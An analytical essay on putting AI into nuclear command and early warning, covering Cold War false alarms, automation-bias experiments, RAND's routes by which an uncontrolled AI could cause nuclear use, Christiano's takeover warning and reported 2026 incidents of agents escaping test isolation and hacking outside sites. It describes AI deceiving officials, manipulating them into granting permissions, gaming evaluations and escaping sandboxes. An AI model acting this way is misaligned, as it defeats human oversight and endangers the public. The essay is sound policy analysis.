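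On 9 November 1979 a large Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough for some people to doubt the warning from the start. According to another account by the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data showed no missiles either, and the scare ended after about six minutes.

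NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data reached the live warning display in a way that nobody could reproduce. The National Security Archive calls the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, a distortion. The sensors showed nothing, so software that read them directly might have exposed the error, while software that read the display would have repeated it. This complicates Lin's argument that AI combining all the sensor data would have reported a real attack.

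A famous story about that night may be wrong. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, recalled a 3 a.m. call from his military assistant, William Odom, who said 250 missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and a third cancelled the alarm a minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) puts them in June 1980. Odom's own notes, published in 2020, raise doubts about Brzezinski's account of the conversation.

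On 3 June 1980, a computer chip worth 46 cents apparently caused a false alarm. NORAD regularly sent messages stating how many missiles the Soviet Union had launched, normally "000". The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the messages reported two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. SAC's bomber crews started their engines. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found nothing unusual and stopped the alert. The error came back three days later, while NORAD was running the computers to find the cause. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that day, records that some crews started their engines again, although this time officers dealt with the problem without a threat assessment conference.

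On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a warning centre near Moscow, received several launch warnings (UPI, 2019). He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles and concluded that the alarm was false. One person's judgement mattered a great deal in this case. Murray, in *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*, quotes Petrov's later explanation: "We are wiser than the computers. We created them."

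### What Petrov prevented

Petrov could not have launched anything, though Murray also repeats the popular description of him as the man who saved the world from nuclear war. His duty was to report a warning to his superiors, and they or the political leadership would have decided whether to retaliate. Orlando's claim that they would almost certainly have ordered a launch is a guess about people who never faced the choice. They would have had the same reason as Petrov to wonder why the Americans had fired only five missiles.

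They might also have been more willing to believe the warning. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior people in the intelligence services, the armed forces and the Politburo feared a Western first strike that year, to varying degrees. Petrov's decision kept a false warning from frightened leaders, but no one can know whether it prevented a war.

The American alarms also show that military preparations can begin before people correct a mistake. After the 1980 incidents, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable action. But crews had already started their engines, and reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see such preparations and respond in kind. An unnamed defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. According to the National Security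 Archive's summary of his criticism, Scott Sagan, a Stanford scholar of nuclear accidents, argued that the same faults could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

### What an alarm means

The doubts in 1979 were reasonable, because attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system, like the software that predicts launches, can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. That false-alarm rate is far lower than the American system's, which gave four false alerts in the seven months from November 1979.

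Suppose also that in peacetime the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Over a million such days, the system would give about 100 false alarms and detect about one attack, so an alarm would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. Now suppose a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to one in 1,000. Over a million such days, the system would detect 999 attacks and still give only about 100 false alarms, so the same message from the same sensor would have about a 91 per cent chance of being real.

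The general rule is

odds of attack after an alarm = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

In this example an alarm multiplies the odds by 0.999 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,990. The table shows what would happen if better software cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold.

| Chance of attack that day | Meaning of an alarm with one false alarm in 10,000 days | Meaning of an alarm with one in 1,000,000 days |
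| --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million (peacetime) | 1% chance of attack | 50% chance of attack |
| One in 1,000 (crisis) | 91% | 99.9% |

Raising the detection rate from 99.9 to 100 per cent would barely change any of these figures. At this level of performance, AI can make an alarm more trustworthy mainly by recognising harmless signals. Agahi gives the example of machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which used an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks.

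The hundredfold improvement would be very valuable, since a false alarm would occur about once in 2,700 years instead of once in 27. But a peacetime alarm would still be as likely to be false as true, and officers who had never seen the system make a mistake would probably think the alarm was more likely to be true.

The number of mistaken launches a system causes depends on how often it gives false alarms and how often people act on them. Suppose people would act on one in 1,000 false alarms from the old system. Its 100 false alarms in a million days would cause an average of 0.1 mistaken launches. The new system would give only one false alarm in that time, but if people had a one-in-five chance of acting on it, the average would be 0.2. With these invented numbers, the new system makes a mistaken launch less likely only if people are less than 100 times as likely to act on one of its false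 alarms as on one of the old system's.

The calculation for a crisis is also less certain than it looks in the table. In a crisis, armed forces disperse missiles, hold exercises and jam each other's sensors, so false alarms may become more common when attack becomes more likely. If they became ten times as common, the old system's figure would fall from 91 per cent to 50 per cent.

Nobody can measure the daily chance of an attack, so leaders have to estimate it. If Soviet leaders in 1983 had put it at one in 1,000 when it was really one in a million, they would have judged an alarm from the old system to be 91 per cent likely to be real instead of 1 per cent. Agahi points out that AI may lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat. People have more of that context, but fear can distort how they use it.

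Adding a second sensor can help more than improving the first. Suppose the old system gives an alarm during the crisis, but an equally good radar that should have detected the missiles by now shows nothing. The radar would miss only one real attack in 1,000, so the probability of an attack falls from 91 per cent to about 1 per cent. American officers had this kind of evidence in 1979 and 1980, when radars and satellites showed no attack. The evidence would be much weaker if one program processed the data from both sensors. A radar that shows nothing also isn't evidence against an attack until the missiles have risen high enough for it to detect them.

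### Experiments on machine advice

Experiments can partly test whether people would trust better software too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. The participants practised five times with feedback and then judged ten pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, how thoroughly they said it had been tested, and whether its advice was right.

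People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. In the study's statistical model, they did so 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants who got every practice round right also changed their answers less often than those who got every one wrong (18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent). Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was correct.

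Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, come closer to measuring automation bias in a military setting. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

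| Result | West Point cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The model estimates are the more useful figures for a false alarm because they show what people did when the machine was wrong. Cadets followed the wrong advice about one time in 12. That rate is encouraging compared with the public's, but it would be too high if a single officer were the only protection against a false attack warning.

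Having several officers judge a warning would be much safer than having one only if they judged it independently. Suppose three officers each accept a false warning as often as the cadets accepted wrong advice, which was once in 12 cases. If they judge independently, all three will accept it about once in 1,750 cases. If two of them follow the third, all three will accept it once in 12. Officers in a warning conference hear one another and often look at the same data, so their actual rate would fall between the two.

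Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The evidence for this is weaker, because their count of rejections seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues counted everyone who didn't switch after correct advice, and their total of 1,592 rounds for the public is close to the number of easier rounds in which an algorithm gave any advice. They acknowledge that some people may have kept their answers out of self-confidence rather than distrust of the algorithm.

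The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whereas the young members of the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The cadets' behaviour is sensible if the description is accurate. But a government would install nuclear warning software only after extensive testing, so officers would have been told to trust it even though the testing could not have included a real attack. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. This supports the worry that people would be too ready to believe an alarm from a system that almost never gave one.

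The experiment has limits as a guide to nuclear warning. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. None of them had a warning officer's experience, and nothing terrible would follow from a wrong answer. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the software has not alerted them, as a warning officer might during a real attack.

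Soldiers and sailors in combat have both trusted faulty machines and rejected correct ones. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the tracking and identification software of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to three deaths. Established practice had favoured the automatic settings. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the aircraft down.

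### Orlando's defence of disobedience

In *Salvific User Error* (*Survival*, 2026), Orlando, who teaches at Benedictine College, says people protect against nuclear war partly because they don't always do as they are told. Drawing on the Cold War strategists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, he argues that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reconsider. An operator's doubt, fear and caution, which may look like defects, give people a chance to notice that something is wrong. Software doesn't hesitate in this way, and it performs badly in situations its designers didn't foresee.

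He would therefore use AI to analyse data, support intelligence work and make systems more reliable, but never to decide on a launch. RTVI reports that he supports his doubts about AI by citing website tests that ask users to prove they are human, and GPT-4's inability to explain its own reasoning. Both are weak evidence about 2026 models, but his broader point, that nobody can write a procedure for every possible fault, doesn't depend on them. In 1979, NORAD's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault even after it had happened.

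The historical record supports human involvement more than it supports disobedience. Petrov is the only person in the four cases who clearly departed from procedure. In 1979 and 1980, officers followed their training by comparing the warnings with data from other sensors, and in 1960 the radar station found its own mistake. Discretion can also make things worse, because an officer who feels free to break a rule to prevent a launch might feel equally free to break one to carry out a launch. This is one reason for the American two-person rule.

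The alarms people remember are also a biased sample, because if a false alarm had led to nuclear war, few people might have survived to study it. Even if the sample were fair, four alarms without a launch would prove little. By the calculation used earlier for crises, they are compatible with a chance of up to 53 per cent that people would fail to stop the next false alarm from leading to a launch.

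The record is also biased in the other direction, because people forget alarms that officers dismissed within seconds. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 incident that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence". Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without setting off alert measures. If people had correctly dismissed 100 comparable alarms, the upper limit on their chance of failing next time would fall to about 3 per cent. But many of the forgotten alarms were probably easy to dismiss, so they are weak evidence of how people would handle a convincing one.

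Even a long run of correct decisions would not show that officers could tell real warnings from false ones. An officer who treated every alarm as false would have been right every time so far, because no alarm has come from a real nuclear attack. The same officer would dismiss the warning of a real attack, and a country that planned to launch on warning would lose the missiles it meant to save. Petrov's good reason for doubting the alarm is better evidence that he could tell the difference than the fact that he turned out to be right.

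AI could also change the judgement that Orlando wants to preserve. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could amplify people's mental blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. Advisers to NTI also warned that AI and other new technologies can corrupt the information people use to make decisions. Petrov could doubt his satellites because an attack with only five missiles made no military sense, but a fault or forgery that showed 500 would not have given him that clue.

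A government that wants officers to doubt their software has to give them something to check it against and practice in checking. Practice matters more as the software improves, because false alarms become rarer and an officer might serve a whole career without seeing one. Regular simulated alarms could provide that practice, but they would have to run on equipment with no connection to the live display. In 1979, American fighters took off after a simulated attack appeared on live warning displays.

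## Whether separation would protect against an AI beyond human control

Officers can check satellite data against radar data because a fault seldom affects both at once. This check would be much weaker against an AI that was beyond human control and trying to deceive them, since it might interfere with both. If an intelligence explosion produced such an AI, keeping AI out of nuclear command would help only if the danger came from inside the command system, or if separation made the system harder to reach from outside.

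### Fixed and updated software

If engineers freeze a small classifier when they install it, an intelligence explosion elsewhere would not make it harder to control. The classifier stays the same, makes no plans and has no tools, though it may be wrong more often as missile designs change.

When a contractor replaces a language model twice a year, each new version may behave in ways that tests of the old one could not reveal. If each version has a 2 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw that its testers miss, and the flaws are independent, a government that installs 20 versions in ten years has about a 33 per cent chance of installing at least one flawed version, compared with 2 per cent if it installs one version and keeps it. New versions would come faster in an intelligence explosion, so a government that kept installing them would take this risk more often.

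The risk also depends on what the software can reach. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, think researchers understand too little about how a model's abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. They suggest looking at three things outside the model: its deployment context (the task and the setting), its affordances (the means it has of affecting the world) and its permissions (what it may do with them). A warning classifier works in about the most dangerous context there is, but it can only put a label on a screen. An agent that defends a command network has a less alarming task but much wider permissions, and a later version that escaped human control would already have those permissions.

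Classifiers eventually need retraining, because new missiles produce new signals. Engineers can retrain one on closed data without making it more general, and compare the old and new versions on the same recordings. But if contractors used AI agents to write its code or prepare its training data, a general model would have influenced the classifier before anyone installed it. A rule that covered only the software running in the warning centre would not prevent this.

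The prospect of an intelligence explosion is therefore a good reason to exclude general models and connected agents, but it only weakly supports excluding a frozen classifier. The case for excluding the classifier has to rely on the evidence about false alarms and automation bias.

### How an uncontrolled AI could affect nuclear use

In a 2025 report, RAND, an American research organisation that helped develop Cold War nuclear strategy, examined three ways AI might lead to nuclear use. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a government could deliberately give AI a part in nuclear decisions, AI could deceive the people who make them, or AI could take control without authorisation. An uncontrolled AI might also influence people without deceiving them, or set two governments against each other. The table shows how full exclusion would affect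 each of these risks.

| Route to nuclear use | Example | Effect of full exclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A role inside NC3 | A general model writes the attack assessment | Blocks it |
| False information reaching leaders | Fabricated evidence of enemy preparations gets into a briefing | Leaves it mostly open |
| Intrusion into supporting systems | An outside AI disrupts communications during a crisis | Hinders it, but also rules out AI defences |
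| Influence over people | An AI persuades or blackmails an official | Leaves it open |
| A crisis between states | One government blames another for an AI's actions | Leaves it open |

Exclusion protects most against an AI that would misuse a role inside NC3. A model with no role there can't write a misleading assessment or quietly drop an option from the president's list. This matters because such a role would be the easiest route for the AI. The government would already have given it access and taught officers to rely on it.

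RAND distinguished "soft" deception, messages about adversaries and politics that lead leaders to think a strike is necessary, from "hard" deception, which manipulates technical data or signals. Exclusion gives some protection against the hard kind because people would read the sensor data without an AI in between, though someone could still tamper with the data before they saw it. It gives almost no protection against the soft kind, which can reach a president through an intelligence report or a television. Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) warns that AI-made disinformation can shape early assessments in a crisis. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* treats disinformation as one of three channels to a war that nobody intended, and cites an example from the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, where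 people presumably made the material for their own purposes. An uncontrolled AI with a reason to spread disinformation could use the same channel.

It is harder to judge whether separation would protect against intrusion. All software has weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists these among the hazards of putting AI into nuclear command. Leaving AI out avoids its weaknesses but not those of the radios, satellites and ordinary programs that nuclear command also uses. Only the broadest form of exclusion, which would also cut links to AI-enabled military networks, would do much to keep an outside AI from getting in. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. They are writing about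 rival states, but an uncontrolled AI could put both sides in that position.

Separating computers does not protect the people who work with them from manipulation, and even Fearon had no solution for an AI that could brainwash or blackmail them. Stix and colleagues add that a highly advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more permissions. An AI could end exclusion itself this way, by persuading officials one at a time that some exception was harmless. A ban written into law would be harder to weaken than an internal policy, because more people would have to agree to change it.

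Keeping AI out of NC3 would protect least against a launch that resulted from a crisis between states. If an AI running on an American company's computers attacked a Chinese power grid, China would have to decide whether to believe that the American government had not ordered the attack. The government might be telling the truth but be unable to prove it. An article in War on the Rocks argues that stopping an AI from seizing the weapons for itself would barely lower the chance of a launch that nobody intended. That claim is too strong for an AI with a role inside NC3, but it is right about a crisis like this, in which people would make every decision.

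### Accidents and adversaries

The benefit of closing one route depends on whether the AI is trying to get through. If each of the five routes independently had a 1 per cent chance of leading to accidental nuclear use over ten years, the combined risk would be 4.9 per cent. Closing one would lower it to 3.9 per cent, a fall of about a fifth.

Suppose an AI is deliberately trying to cause nuclear use and can try five routes one after another, each with an even chance of success. Closing one route lowers its overall chance of success only from about 97 to about 94 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a failed attempt might alert people in time to stop the next. But an adversary, unlike an accident, can look for another route when one is closed.

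Exclusion is therefore better protection against faulty AI than against hostile superintelligence. This is awkward for an argument that starts from an intelligence explosion, because an explosion would make the hostile case more likely. Stix and colleagues also stress that AI systems could still malfunction even if the problem of their pursuing the wrong goals were solved. Exclusion would keep its full value against those malfunctions.

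### RAND on extinction

The RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines whether AI could kill everyone, which is a narrower question than whether it could start a nuclear war. Michael Vermeer, its lead author, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it with scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change. They did not consider whether AI would try to kill everyone.

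In the nuclear case, they assumed that AI could somehow launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. Vermeer gives three reasons why some people would probably survive. Humans are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all. Even if the warheads burned the places with the most fuel, the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. And there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. The report, as The Sociable quotes it, found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons.

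The other two scenarios worried the team more. It thought a combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone, though an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. If this is right, an AI that wanted to destroy humanity would have better means than nuclear weapons, and keeping it out of nuclear command would not stop it. The team thought nuclear weapons might still play a supporting role, since strikes on the remaining population centres could kill people who had survived a pathogen.

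Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people

Exclusion affects the second, and only for nuclear weapons. The fourth is more reassuring, at least for now, because an AI that depends on power stations and technicians would destroy its own support in a nuclear war, and so would have a strong reason to avoid one. That reason would not prevent a war that an AI started by mistake. Vermeer writes that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but a nuclear war could.

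Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI could take as long as it liked over its plans, because people would probably not regain control once they had lost it. This is a good objection to treating the present number of warheads, or the present need for human technicians, as permanent limits, but it doesn't show that an AI would have the objective of causing human extinction.

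Extinction is too high a threshold for nuclear policy, since RAND's test would count a war that killed two billion people as a failed attempt to cause it. An AI seeking power also might not need to launch a weapon, because a believable threat to do so could be enough to make governments obey. Separation would make such a threat harder to carry out and less believable, which is perhaps the best reason for someone who fears a hostile AI to support it.

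### Christiano's warning

The most prominent recent case for expecting loss of control soon comes from Paul Christiano, who gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. He helped invent the method of training on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible, and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military.

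Part of his argument is about speed. He cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports him saying that AI systems completed fewer than 2 per cent of the jobs acceptably a year earlier, and about 40 per cent by November. He also said that AI had produced more progress in mathematics that October than the previous decade had seen. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he thinks the same could happen in machine learning, which resembles mathematics but is messier and needs more computing power for its experiments. That need for computing power is one of the main reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion.

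The other part is about training. Christiano argues that current methods produce models that seek high scores, and that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, this is a serious problem for any government that plans to update the AI in its command system. The model would also seek a high score on the certification test, so a pass would become weaker evidence of safety as the model became more capable.

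He admits that no quantitative model supports his estimate and that any number is a subjective opinion. His "coin flip" is the chance of a takeover if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, which he doesn't expect. Infobae notes that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. Those figures don't assume reckless development, so comparing them with the coin flip can't show how far his view has moved. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the host put Christiano's estimate of the chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slowed down.

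Sceptics reject numbers like these. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, regards every such estimate as a wild guess and thinks an AI catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* reports that Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, puts the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero. Huang's company sells the chips that AI runs on, while Infobae relays the observation that some safety organisations raise money more easily when the danger seems urgent. These interests don't show which side is right. Christiano's evidence is stronger about how fast AI is improving than about whether it would try to take over, and he acknowledges that the companies hold much of the information needed to check his claims.

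### The agent incidents of 2026

Christiano's main example of the second danger is from July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected them, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have acknowledged incidents of their own.

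None of the reported cases involved a nuclear system. In Big Technology's *Here's Everything OpenAI's Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking*, the case closest to the armed forces is agent activity on a US Navy website. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* adds that the disclosures do not establish that agents compromised any sensitive US government system.

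Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome or aim to take over completely. Those are large differences. The agents were trying to do well in an evaluation, and in many of the other cases, agents were looking for answers to ordinary research questions.

The incidents are more useful as evidence about separation. TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* reports that OpenAI had described its test environment as "a highly isolated environment", but the agents got out. In June an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government health site, and CNN reports that the company did not learn of it until August. An organisation can therefore wrongly believe that it has isolated an AI and take two months to find out. Military engineers presumably build stronger barriers than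 a company does for a test, and keeping an AI out of a closed network is easier than keeping it inside one that needs outside software. But a government that relied on separation would have to keep testing it against the most capable attackers it could find.

The Australian case is also a mild example of a crisis between states. The prime minister publicly accused an American company's agents of hacking into the country's health insurance system, and the Senate called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify. Australia is an American ally, and the two countries were not in a confrontation. If China had made a similar discovery during a dispute over Taiwan, it might have responded more severely than by asking executives to testify.

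### What exclusion could do in three years

Christiano expects an AI that attempted a takeover to have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. It would have these advantages even if no government had put AI into nuclear command. He recommends transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and probably slowing down now, all of which would take effect before anyone loses control of AI. Someone who shares his fears has more reason to work on these measures than on a rule about warning centres.

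His timetable weakens the case for exclusion in another way. If most of the danger came within three years, the United States would not yet have replaced command equipment that is too old to run current AI, so a ban would have little AI to remove. It would mainly affect planning tools and the connected conventional networks, which are getting new software soonest. If the danger came later or built up slowly, a ban would matter more, because it would limit what designers could build into the new equipment.

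## Whether a ban can be defined, agreed and checked

A ban must specify what designers may not build into new command equipment, and "no AI" is too vague. Computers have picked missile plumes out of satellite data since the 1970s, and few people would want to switch them off. A new radar might contain a small trained classifier that removes flocks of birds from the display, and the air force that bought the radar might not know the classifier is there.

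### Three ways to draw the line

A ban could be defined by technique, allowing rule-based software and forbidding anything that learned from data. Saltini's proposed moratorium on neural networks took this approach. But the line between the two kinds of software can be unclear. Suppose a program raises an alert whenever a heat source is brighter than some threshold. The program is rule-based if an engineer chooses the threshold, but it has learned from data if another program chooses the threshold by comparing 10,000 recordings. The two finished programs could be identical, so an inspector could tell them apart only by finding out how the engineers had made them. A ban limited to neural networks would mostly avoid this difficulty, but it would go out of date if developers replaced neural networks with another technique, which an intelligence explosion would make more likely.

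A ban could instead list jobs that no software may do, however it works, such as judging whether an attack is under way or ranking nuclear options. This would also cover techniques not yet invented. But the jobs overlap. For example, a filter that discards sunlight on clouds has in effect judged that the light is not a missile. Software can also do a forbidden job from outside nuclear command, for instance when an intelligence model's forecast of an attack reaches the president.

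The third possibility is to define the ban by the effect of failure. Engineers would suppose that a component gave the worst possible output at the worst moment, and reject it if that error could lead to a launch, or block a valid order, without a second, independent mistake. This deals with the classifier hidden in the radar, because the engineers would test the radar as a whole without needing to know what was inside. But they would need to know what the radar was connected to and whether its operators would notice an error. Shanahan doubts that any simulation can capture all this and concludes that there may be "no better case for applying the precautionary principle". Under that principle, those who want to install AI would have to show that it is safe.

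The table applies the three tests to six kinds of software.

| Software | By technique | By function | By effect of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written program that detects missile plumes | Allowed | Allowed, if people judge what the plumes mean | Allowed, if radar staff check independently |
| Trained filter inside a purchased radar | Banned | Allowed, on the same condition | Allowed, if satellite staff check independently |
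| Model that predicts when parts will wear out | Banned | Allowed | Allowed, if routine tests continue |
| Cyber-defence agent that can change network settings | Banned | Allowed | Banned, if one error could cut off the president |
| Language model that writes the attack assessment | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Dead hand that follows fixed rules | Allowed | Banned | Banned |

A ban defined only by technique gives the oddest results, because it forbids software for ordering spare parts but permits a machine that retaliates by itself. A government setting rules for its own forces would probably do best to forbid a few jobs outright and apply the failure test to everything else. The failure test would not work in a treaty, because its result depends on how each country has connected its equipment, which is secret. A short list of forbidden jobs is more realistic for a treaty, and governments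 have already started one.

### What governments have promised

The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have all promised human control in some form, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea.

| Date | Who | What people must control | Form |
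| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | Britain | Its nuclear weapons, politically and at all times | Defence AI strategy |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Joint paper for a treaty conference |
| October 2022 | United States | The same, for starting and ending nuclear use | Nuclear Posture Review |
| November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmation by Biden and Xi at a meeting |
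| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress | The execution of the president's decisions | Statement of policy in a defence act |
| November 2025 | China | All relevant weapons systems, with people ultimately responsible | White paper |
| February 2026 | India | Decisions on nuclear weapons | Statement in Geneva |
| May 2026 | United States | Informing and executing the president's decisions, "in all cases" | Report to a treaty conference |
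| 2026 | Russia | Nuclear weapons generally, with human judgement playing "a decisive role" | Report to the same conference |

None of these is a treaty, and only the American defence act is law. In section 1638, Congress wrote that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action. This wording is weaker than a prohibition, and the principle covers only how people carry out the president's decision. The other American commitments are executive policy, which a president could change without Congress's approval.

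Some of the promises cover more of the process leading to a launch than others. Lin's unsupervised chain of software from satellite to president would be compatible with what Biden and Xi affirmed. It would arguably break the 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France, which also covers actions critical to "informing" a decision. But even that promise requires only that people take part, so one analyst approving the software's output might be enough to keep it. No government in the table has promised to keep AI out of warning, planning or communications.

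For weapons in general, the Pentagon adopted a definition of "in the loop" in 2012 that requires a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the weapon can attack without that person's approval. These terms have no agreed meaning for a warning centre, which has no targets to authorise. Russia opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't clearly define them. The objection is fair, although Russia has its own reasons for not wanting to be bound.

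The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argued that none of the main international initiatives dealt adequately with AI that advises people. *AI and Nuclear Command*, published in the organisation's magazine in November 2026, calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, but most nuclear powers voted against it. A committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine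 opponents. Six have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". It therefore assumed that some systems would contain AI. It also asked for voluntary reporting, common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on its provisional agenda for the following year (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

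Britain, France and the United States had promised something similar in 2022, so they presumably objected to other parts of the text. The Assembly applied human control to the whole command system, not just to decisions, and treated it as a temporary measure until states eliminate nuclear weapons. Britain and France did not vote against a broader resolution on military AI that the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 to 5, which suggests that they objected specifically to the nuclear text. The United States and Russia opposed both resolutions. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the nuclear resolution as a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments will limit.

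Even the states most opposed to nuclear weapons have not demanded that AI be excluded from nuclear command and control. The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference on 4 December 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026) reports that they warned that AI in nuclear command and early warning could raise the risks. Their request to the nine nuclear states, none of which attended, was again to ensure human control.

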